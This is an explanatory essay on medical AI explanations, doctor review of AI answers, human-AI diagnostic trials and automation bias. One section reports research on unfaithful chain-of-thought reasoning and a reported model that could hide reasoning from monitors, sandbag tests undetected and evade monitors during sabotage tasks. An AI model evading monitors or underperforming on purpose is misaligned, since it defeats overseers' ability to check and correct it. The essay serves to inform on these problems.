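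In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust, but such ratings do not show that anyone made better decisions. A third study compared explanation methods on 118 people without medical expertise. They preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how the image would have to change for the answer to change. This is closer to what a doctor wants to know, but the researchers measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could score well on all three.

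*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more encouraging result but has the same problem. Explanations helped clinicians, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded clinicians to agree every time would have looked ideal. To find out whether explanations improve control, researchers have to include wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

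### Reasons in the model's own words

An LLM can give its reasons in sentences, which a doctor can compare with the patient's record. Many LLMs write out long reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text one word or word fragment at a time, and each new piece depends on the text before it, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. On a hard problem, the answer often has to depend on that reasoning, because the network has a fixed number of layers and can only extend a calculation by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

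However, nothing in this process ensures that the text is a complete record of what produced the answer. Suppose a patient writes, "My sister thinks it's just reflux." That remark might tip the model towards reflux, after which it writes an argument based on the burning pain and the timing of meals. A doctor could check every sentence of that argument and find it true, even though the argument omits the remark that decided the answer.

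An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows that a model can easily produce reasons for a choice it did not make. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first asked the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of the model's reply so that it chose the option the model had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. When the inserted opening was a factual error or an obviously wrong answer about someone else's preference, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. The danger of invented reasons may therefore be greatest where the facts leave room for judgement, as they do in many treatment decisions.

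Developers also use a model's written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour, but this has become less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's monitorability, the degree to which someone who reads the reasoning can detect what the model is doing, had decreased compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

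These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide something. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The company nevertheless concluded that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. In a 2025 paper, some OpenAI researchers and their co-authors described monitoring the chain of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

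The design of future models could make the problem worse. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more calculation between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read. A doctor would still get an explanation from such a model, but it would cover less of the reasoning behind the answer.

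### Finding features inside a network

Researchers can also skip the model's account and study its internal activity. A network turns an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which most entries are zero. In the version used by Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, a list of 768 numbers becomes one of 3,840. Training minimises

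‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where z is the original list, h is the longer one and ẑ is the attempt to rebuild z from h. The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises large or numerous entries in h, and λ sets the balance between the two. Entries in the new list, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, although the method does not guarantee it. On medical images, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of a model's performance using only ten such features.

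Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, used this method to explain a fault in MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. The model sometimes changed its answer about a chest X-ray when they reworded the question without changing its meaning. They collected 158 clear examples and compared the model's features before and after the rewording, and one feature, number 3818 in the 17th of 34 layers, stood out.

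To find out what the feature responded to, they varied the wording of the question while keeping the image and the medical content the same. The feature seemed to track how formal the question was. Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" It was not simply detecting medical vocabulary or a word such as "evidence", since "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" gave 342 and "Any evidence of X here?" only 68. Formal questions made the model more likely to answer "no", and casual ones "yes".

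To test whether the feature caused the changed answers or only correlated with them, Sadanandan and Behzadan subtracted its contribution and let the model finish its calculation. On average this undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. Switching the feature off for every question cut the rate of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, so other features must also be involved, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting every question in one standard form, which requires no knowledge of the network, cut the rate to 12.4% and reduced accuracy less.

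A radiologist who typed one question and read "no" would have no reason to suspect that different wording might have changed the answer. The finding is more useful to the developer, who can change the model, or to a hospital, which can standardise the questions. A more consistent model also does not necessarily rely more on the X-ray. MedGemma 27B, a larger version, changed its answers half as often as the 4B model on one set of questions. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger model kept the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one.

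Removing an unwanted feature does not necessarily remove the problem it reveals. Witte and colleagues used a model of prostate tissue images to predict whether cancer would return within five years of surgery. To counter shortcut learning directly, they trained a simple classifier to tell which of two scanners had produced an image, found the features it relied on most, and set these to zero before training the recurrence predictor.

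The gains were small. On images from the two familiar scanning set-ups, the best version raised the average AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.684 to 0.696. On images prepared or scanned differently from those used in training, the AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.622, but only after the researchers had removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features. With that version, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images was still about 0.07. Performance fell on one of the four unfamiliar sets. The researchers had found features that identified the scanner, but most of the difficulty with unfamiliar images had other causes.

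### Getting a model to report what it represents

Researchers have to interpret features, but some internal activity in an LLM can be translated directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method for this called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later. To find these patterns, the researchers calculate how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, where the model selects its next word, and average this effect over a thousand texts. When applied to a new text, the lens lists words that the model is ready to output, even if it never does.

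Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a user who mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger. The lens shows "WARNING" and "dangerous" while the model is still reading the message. The patterns for such words can also affect the model's answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens while it computes the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6".

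Only a small part of what a model represents is available to it in this form. Gurnee and colleagues split the internal representation of various concepts into the part that the lens captures and the remainder, and found that the captured part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, but replaced one of the two parts with the corresponding part for a different sport. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the captured part, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

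A model can also use information that does not pass through this reportable part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. If a diagnostic model used a clue in this automatic way, asking the model about the clue might not reveal that it had been used.

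What a model reports also differs from what it could report. In the experiment with the inserted choices, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens immediately after the option the model had earlier rejected, although the reply went on to defend that option. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for getting a model to report what it represents rather than what a reviewer would accept.

Developers can reward a model for true answers only when they know which answers are true. Suppose they want a model to report whether a high score on a mammogram came from the tissue or from a quirk of the X-ray machine. They can train it on images for which experts know the answer. On those images, the model earns the same reward whether it reports what it represents or predicts what the experts would say. The two strategies give different answers only when the experts are mistaken or cannot tell,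 which is when a doctor most needs the model. The training gives developers no reason to expect the honest strategy, and imitating the experts may be easier to learn.

Part of this problem is easier in medicine because the correct diagnosis often becomes known later. If a biopsy finds cancer in a woman whom every radiologist cleared, developers can reward a model that gave her mammogram a high score. But the biopsy does not show why the model gave that score, so developers cannot use it to train the model to report its reasons.

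The Jacobian lens helps because it reads the model's activity and does not rely on an explanation that a reviewer will judge. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on another model. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the lens is enough to catch a misbehaving model. The lens names only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, the researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists, and a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it. A mammography network that outputs only a score has no vocabulary for the lens to use. Another approach is to have a second model argue against the first, but that does not reveal what either model represents internally.

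### Explanations or validated performance

Some doctors and regulators want an explanation for each decision. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* argues that AI recommendations have to be interpretable to earn clinicians' trust, particularly when a patient's life is at stake. According to the University of Michigan, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The case for explanations is strongest when the patient is unusual. A system may be right for 95% of patients, but a doctor has to decide whether the patient in the room is one of the other 5% and cannot tell from the average.

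Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods are too unreliable to justify decisions about individual patients. They oppose making explanations a condition of clinical use and would rather developers test systems rigorously, both where they built them and elsewhere. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

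The trials of heatmaps support Ghassemi and her colleagues. The better counterargument is that validation can miss shortcuts, which explanations can help find before a system reaches patients. At that stage, specialists have time to compare hundreds of cases and repeat the test with the suspicious clue removed. A doctor looking at a single patient's heatmap cannot make these checks.

An explanation is also more useful if the doctor can check it against something outside the model. Taewoo Kang, the surgeon who questioned Watson's taxane recommendations, could do this by reading the supporting study, without knowing how Watson worked. The clinicians who saw low bone density highlighted on an X-ray had to work out what this meant for the model's reliability, and the explanation did not restore most of the lost accuracy. If a developer had tested that model separately on patients over 80, the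 results would probably have revealed the fault before any clinician had to interpret a heatmap.

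## When a doctor's review improves on the AI's answer

A doctor may be able to improve on an AI system's answers without seeing how it reached them, provided the doctor's changes correct more answers than they spoil. This depends partly on the doctor's judgement and partly on the AI's accuracy, because a very accurate system leaves few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil.

### The break-even point

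Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share f of its right answers. After review, the right answers are the ones that the AI got right and the reviewer left alone, plus the errors that the reviewer corrected:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Without review, accuracy would be a. The difference is (1 − a)c − af, so review raises accuracy only if

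(1 − a)c > af

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers, so that c = 0.5 and f = 0.05. For every 1,000 patients, this reviewer has the following effect on four systems of different quality:

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 97% | 15 | about 49 | 93.65% |
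| 99% | 5 | about 50 | 94.55% |

The same doctor, working with the same care, adds six percentage points to the first system's accuracy and takes more than three from the third's. Review improves on the AI's answers only when the AI's accuracy is below c/(c + f), where c is the share of the AI's errors that the doctor corrects and f is the share of its right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. Here that threshold is about 91%. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors must change fewer than about 1.5% of its right answers to wrong ones to improve accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%.

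A doctor who always uses their own diagnosis instead of the AI's improves accuracy only if they are more accurate than the AI. A less accurate doctor can still help, but only by accepting the AI's answer in most disagreements and overriding it mainly when it is wrong.

A hospital can test this without estimating c or f. It needs to establish the true diagnosis only for cases where the doctor changed the AI's answer, then count how many changes went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. In the table, 50 of about 95 such changes are improvements when the AI is 90% accurate, but only 15 of about 64 when it is 97% accurate.

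The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, and it leaves out the time review takes and anything else a doctor does for the patient. The table also holds c and f fixed as the AI improves, which is a more doubtful assumption. Developers may first eliminate the errors that doctors spot most easily, which would lower c. Doctors may also override a better system less often because they trust it more, which would lower both c and f. A hospital therefore can't assume that its reviewers' results with one version of a system will hold for the next.

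Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If each corrected error would have done harm H and each spoiled answer does harm h, review is worthwhile when (1 − a)cH exceeds afh. With the 97% system, the corrected errors must therefore be more than about 3.2 times as harmful as the new ones. This could easily be true if the reviewer catches missed heart attacks but also causes some unnecessary nights in hospital.

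In the German breast screening programme, radiologists who overruled the software's "normal" tag recalled about 95 women for every cancer they found, or about 94 false alarms per cancer. These overrides greatly reduced the number of correct answers. They were still worthwhile if the benefit of finding one cancer outweighs the harm of about 94 false alarms, a question that the formula cannot be used to settle.

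### How AI alone compares with doctors

The best-known recent comparison used real emergency patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1, an LLM from late 2024, the written records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. Two senior physicians received the same records. For three moments in each patient's visit, the model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, scored them. These are the shares of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

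| | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when the least information was available. By admission, it had found the diagnosis in only two more patients than the better of the two doctors, and chance could explain the difference.

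An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the patient selection in more detail. The researchers chose patients at random from those admitted to the hospital, so the test leaves out everyone the emergency department sent home and does not show how well the model would have recognised who could safely leave. The title no longer included "superhuman" when *Science* published the study.

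Listing five possible diagnoses is also easier than treating a patient. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, more than what the exact diagnosis is. The model worked only from text. From the second stage onwards, that text included an examining doctor's findings, so even when the model worked "alone", it depended on a doctor's skill in noticing and recording symptoms and signs.

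The same researchers tested an earlier version of the model on several sets of written cases. On five cases about managing a patient's treatment, it had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors who used conventional references. On six diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better at naming diagnoses that are dangerous to miss, which is the more relevant comparison for a reviewer who cares about the most harmful errors.

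Two papers in *Nature* in June 2026 went beyond lists of diagnoses. In one, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built MIRA, a program that uses LLMs to work through a case from the first question to the treatment plan. MIRA could order tests, prescribe drugs and book operations in a simulated hospital record system. The cases came from real patients at the same Boston hospital, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. A second LLM played the patient and answered questions using the patient's documented history.

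MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases. Working with the same simulated patients, four specialists reached 78.1%, and a group of mostly trainee doctors reached 71.1%. MIRA's lead over the specialists was largest in pancreatitis, at 95.2% against 78.6%. Both MIRA and the doctors were weaker on pneumonia and urinary infections.

Some of this lead may come from how the researchers set up the test. They offered 246 blood measurements one by one, without the ready-made panels that doctors normally order. MIRA requested 51.1% of the measurements that the real patients had received, while the specialists requested 28.3%. Selecting dozens of separate tests is tedious for a person but trivial for a program. The researchers also kept only patients whose first diagnosis in the emergency department matched the final one. This excluded people whom the hospital had first admitted with the wrong diagnosis,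 who might have benefited most from a second opinion.

In a smaller experiment, MIRA decided whether 80 patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung should stay in hospital. It admitted all 38 who needed to stay, but also 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. All nine errors were unnecessary admissions, so a doctor reviewing the decisions could improve them only by sending people home. If the doctor discharged all nine but also one patient who needed to stay, accuracy would rise, but the patients might still be worse off.

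The other system, Google's AMIE, talks with patients by text. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, compared it with 21 primary care doctors in 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors played the patients. Specialists who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases after the first visit, compared with 72% for the doctors. After the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%.

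AMIE and the doctors differed most in how precisely their plans described treatment, with AMIE scoring 96% and the doctors 62% at the first visit. A plan that names the drug, dose and duration is more useful than one that just recommends an antibiotic. But a doctor who writes less may still know the dose, and in a real clinic the prescribing software would require the doctor to enter it. The doctors practised in Canada and India, while the cases followed British guidelines. They could consult those guidelines for as long as they liked, but that is not the same as using them every week.

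AMIE was much less impressive on a separate test about medicines. On the harder questions, it answered 57.9% correctly even when it could look things up, while the doctors answered 47.8% correctly. A system can therefore outperform its reviewers and still make many mistakes for them to correct. Liévin and colleagues say AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

Doctors still do better than AI on some tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, six ultrasound physicians detected basic errors in reports with 66.7% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for commercial LLMs. The LLMs scored higher at assessing response to treatment and recommending follow-up. The doctors' advantage in finding errors is encouraging for their use as reviewers, but finding a mistake in a colleague's report is a different task from finding one in a fluent, mostly correct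 AI answer.

A model with a good average score can also give dangerous advice. A survey of medical AI tests that accompanies *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) describes NOHARM, in which specialists assessed possible recommendations for 100 real patients. In 22.2% of cases, the worst of 31 LLMs gave advice that could cause severe harm. Models' scores on other medical tests only moderately predicted their safety on NOHARM.

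### Whether the doctor is right when the AI is wrong

To predict what a reviewer might add, researchers need to know how often the doctor is right in the cases that the AI gets wrong. They can't work this out from the overall accuracy of each. In Brodeur's study of 76 emergency patients, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 cases when given the information available at arrival, while the better doctor found it in 42. Those totals would be the same whether the doctor was right about all 25 of the model's misses or none of them.

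For MIRA, the published statistics allow a fuller answer. Ferber and colleagues compared it with the specialists using a test that considers only cases in which one side was right and the other wrong. Its exact p-value was 0.000287. Together with the two accuracies, this fits only one division of the 311 cases:

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

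The specialists were less accurate than MIRA overall, but they had the correct diagnosis in 18 of its 38 failures. If someone could always tell which of the two was right, the pair would diagnose 291 patients correctly, or 93.6%, compared with 87.8% for MIRA alone. This would be complementarity, meaning that doctor and AI together do better than either does alone.

No specialist can always tell when MIRA is wrong. Specialists who insisted on their own diagnosis every time would correct MIRA's answer for 18 patients and spoil it for 48. To improve on MIRA's results, they would have to accept its answer in most of the 48 cases where it was right and keep their own in most of the 18 where they were right. If they accepted MIRA's answer in three quarters of the 48, they would still spoil 12, so they would need to keep at least 13 of their 18 correct diagnoses.

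The doctors in this experiment never saw MIRA's diagnosis, so the experiment does not show how well they would have reviewed it. A doctor who had seen it might have recognised at once that it was right, or might have abandoned a correct diagnosis of their own. Only studies in which doctors see the AI's diagnosis can measure this.

### Doctors and AI working together

The trials that let doctors use an LLM have mostly found that the doctors did no better than the LLM alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues ran an early one, published in 2024, in which 50 doctors diagnosed up to six written cases, some of them with access to GPT-4. In 2025 Goh's group repeated the exercise with 92 doctors and five cases about managing treatment. In the same year, Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google had 20 doctors list up to ten diagnoses for difficult published cases. The survey with *Toward a test of medical AI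 superintelligence* gives these results:

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first trial, the doctors had a tool that scored 92% and gained almost nothing from it. In the second, they did about as well as the AI alone. Wei Xing, a computer scientist at Sheffield, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026) that similar figures for the management cases might reflect doctors deferring to the AI without realising it. That is possible, but similar averages do not prove it, because doctors who rejected some good advice and corrected some bad advice could end up with the same score.

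These experiments also differ from the review that the formula describes, in which a doctor approves or rejects a finished answer. The doctors in the experiments had a case to solve and a chatbot they could question, so a low score might mean that they asked poor questions or none. The 2024 trial is now mainly of historical interest, since both the model and most doctors' experience with such tools have changed.

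Research outside medicine has found similar results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than both, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to lower its performance.

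Two experiments in the analysis show this pattern. In one, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%, so the people spoiled more of the AI's answers than they corrected. In the other, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. One explanation is that people who know a subject well can also tell when a machine's answer about it is wrong. If so, doctors may struggle to catch the errors of a system that is better than they are.

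The pattern is an average, though, and the result can depend on how people and AI share the work. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each diagnosed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and differed, with comments on both. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%.

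The AI alone scored 90% in that trial, which was not significantly higher than either collaborative group's score. The clinicians came much closer to the AI than the doctors in Goh's first trial had, but they still did not outperform it. Setting out the disagreements in writing seems to have helped them accept good advice, but the trial did not establish that it helped them reject bad advice, which a reviewer also needs to do.

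Another approach doesn't require the doctor to judge the AI. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller, Julian Berger and colleagues had five LLMs diagnose more than 2,000 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed on an online platform. They then used a fixed rule to combine the answers of various groups, without any member seeing another's answers. Mixed groups of doctors and LLMs were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only LLMs.

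The reason was that doctors and LLMs tended to make different mistakes, so doctors often had the right diagnosis when an LLM failed. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and each case has only two possible answers, the majority is right in 89.6% of cases. That falls to 80% if all three always fail on the same patients. Adding a third LLM that resembles the first two may therefore help less than adding a doctor with a lower score.

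These were written cases, and the LLMs are now old. Newer models may have lost some of the weaknesses that doctors made up for. A hospital that adopted the method would also have to pay doctors to diagnose every patient before seeing the AI's answer, which costs far more than having them approve a report. But the method preserves the doctor's independent opinion, which the 18 patients in the MIRA comparison would have needed.

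An AI can also review a doctor's work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced an OpenAI-based assistant that reads what the clinician enters during a visit and flags possible mistakes. The clinician makes the final decision. Robert Korom and colleagues, some of whom worked for the two companies, compared 39,849 visits with and without the assistant in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Independent physicians reviewing a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant.

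The same formula applies to this arrangement if a is the clinician's accuracy. A clinician who makes more errors than an AI leaves more for the second reader to catch, and the clinician can dismiss a false alert. The German screening software worked this way when it alerted radiologists to an exam they had already judged normal. Neither arrangement relies on the doctor to find the AI's rare errors.

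Although the Kenyan patients' records contained fewer errors, Korom and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how many patients reported not feeling better afterwards. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could be too small to detect in such a survey. Still, if the researchers had measured only the quality of the records, they would have reported a success.

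### The argument for removing the reviewer

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Ezekiel Emanuel (a former White House health adviser), Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Drawing on the trials of doctors and AI, they argued that doctors who try to correct an AI will probably make its performance worse.

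They say AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while reliance on it erodes doctors' skills. They add that in medicine and elsewhere, when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. From this they infer that a human in the loop, or on it, will do more harm than good. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, medical workflows by 2030.

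Two of the four authors could profit if regulators and insurers accepted care without a doctor. Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI and in medical AI companies, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, which provides primary care with the help of AI. Their financial interest is a good reason to look closely at how the authors chose and read their evidence, though it does not make the argument wrong.

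The condition for useful review can be rearranged as c/f > a/(1 − a). The right-hand side is 9 when the AI is 90% accurate, about 32 at 97% and 199 at 99.5%. If the AI improves enough, any reviewer who keeps changing the same share of its right answers to wrong ones will do more harm than good, however diligent the reviewer is.

The evidence is weak that medicine has nearly reached the point where a doctor's review no longer improves on the AI's answer. o1 found the diagnosis in 67.1% of emergency patients on arrival, so it was right only about twice as often as it was wrong. A reviewer who corrected half of its misses could have changed nearly a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy. Doctors might not correct half, but comparing average accuracy doesn't show whether they would.

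Emanuel and colleagues also treat the tendency for AI to do better alone than with a doctor as if it were nearly a rule. Vaccaro's meta-analysis supports them on average, and so do Goh's first trial and McDuff's. But Everett's trial found no significant difference between the AI and the clinicians who worked with it, and the mixed groups in Zöller's study beat the LLMs. An AI that is better than doctors overall can still fail on patients whom a doctor would have diagnosed correctly, as MIRA did. Whether review helps in those cases depends on how the hospital organises it. For instance, a hospital could let doctors override the AI only in the kinds of case where they have a record of being right.

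Some public replies did not address this question. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that nobody with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Many patients would agree, but treating chest pain involves an examination and often a procedure, while Emanuel and colleagues wrote about cognitive tasks. A patient may also want a doctor present without benefiting from the doctor's power to overrule the AI's diagnosis.

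A more serious objection is that the studies did not measure what happens to patients. The survey accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight comparisons, including those of Brodeur, Ferber and Liévin, and concludes that such findings do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, said in the Science Media Centre responses that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as better care for patients. Tools also have to help staff in busy hospitals make better decisions and avoid harm and unnecessary tests.

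In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), Ranji responded to the JAMA article by drawing on medicine's long experience with trying to improve the quality of care. That field has traditionally distinguished the structure of care, such as staff and equipment, from its process, such as following a guideline or naming the right diagnosis, and from its outcomes. The distinction matters in the Kenyan study, where the assistant improved the process without a detectable change in how patients felt.

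If simulated cases cannot show that AI alone is safe, they also cannot show that a doctor's approval makes it safer. A fair test would give one group of patients the AI's unreviewed plan and another group the plan after a doctor's review, then track both groups' health. None of the experiments described here did this, and such a test would be hard to justify until a system had earned some trust on less risky tasks.

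Such a trial would also have to be large. Suppose the AI is right for 97% of patients and review raises this to 97.5%. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large health service could recruit that many for a disease as common as pneumonia, but for a rare disease it might have to decide whether to keep the reviewer without a conclusive trial.

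## How reviewers go wrong and lose skill

Reviewers who check an AI's answers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias leads them to accept a wrong answer despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist notices a faint fracture but still signs off on the AI's "no fracture". Algorithm aversion leads them to reject the AI's answer even when it is more reliable than their own judgment, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct alert because last week's was false. Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to check the AI, and those who train with it from the start may never acquire that skill.

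### Too much trust and too little

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Losing trust in an AI can be sensible, though. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and radiography students X-rays of arms and hands, along with the opinion of an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 exams. The participants' trust in the AI fell between the start and the end of the study, even though nobody told them the correct answers. Because the AI was wrong so often, this was hardly algorithm aversion.

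Warning doctors that the AI makes mistakes is meant to counter automation bias, but it also makes them doubt the AI's right answers. Suppose an AI is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. A trusting reviewer corrects 20 of its 100 errors and changes 9 of its right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 911 patients with a correct diagnosis. After a stern warning, the reviewer corrects 50 errors but spoils 72 right answers, so the total falls to 878. By the formula for useful review, a remedy at this level of accuracy must raise the share of errors corrected by at least nine percentage points for every extra percentage point of right answers spoiled, or fewer patients will be diagnosed correctly.

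Real reviewers face the same trade-off. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) had three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read them first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with an AI whose threshold suited ordinary screening. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed before, so their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%.

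With the AI, readers also correctly cleared more healthy women, so the missed cancers are not simply a case of automation bias. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only six the other way, and 111 of those 168 changes were correct. Telling the radiologists to ignore the AI might have caught most of the missed cancers, but it would also have brought back many false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the AI drew readers towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. A hospital that wants a different balance may do better to change the AI's threshold than to warn its radiologists against trusting it too much.

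### What wrong advice does

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology used no real AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, accompanied every image. For the first ten, the suggestion was always right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. For 12 of the other 40, it was wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

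| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced ones graded more than half of those images incorrectly. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

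The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test images, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the experiment does not show how many errors automation bias causes in a clinic. Doctors in a clinic may follow a wrong suggestion even more readily than those in the experiment did. Radiologists who see a dubious suggestion every few images have a chance to become suspicious, while those who use a good system may go weeks without seeing one. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so some of the errors might have happened anyway.

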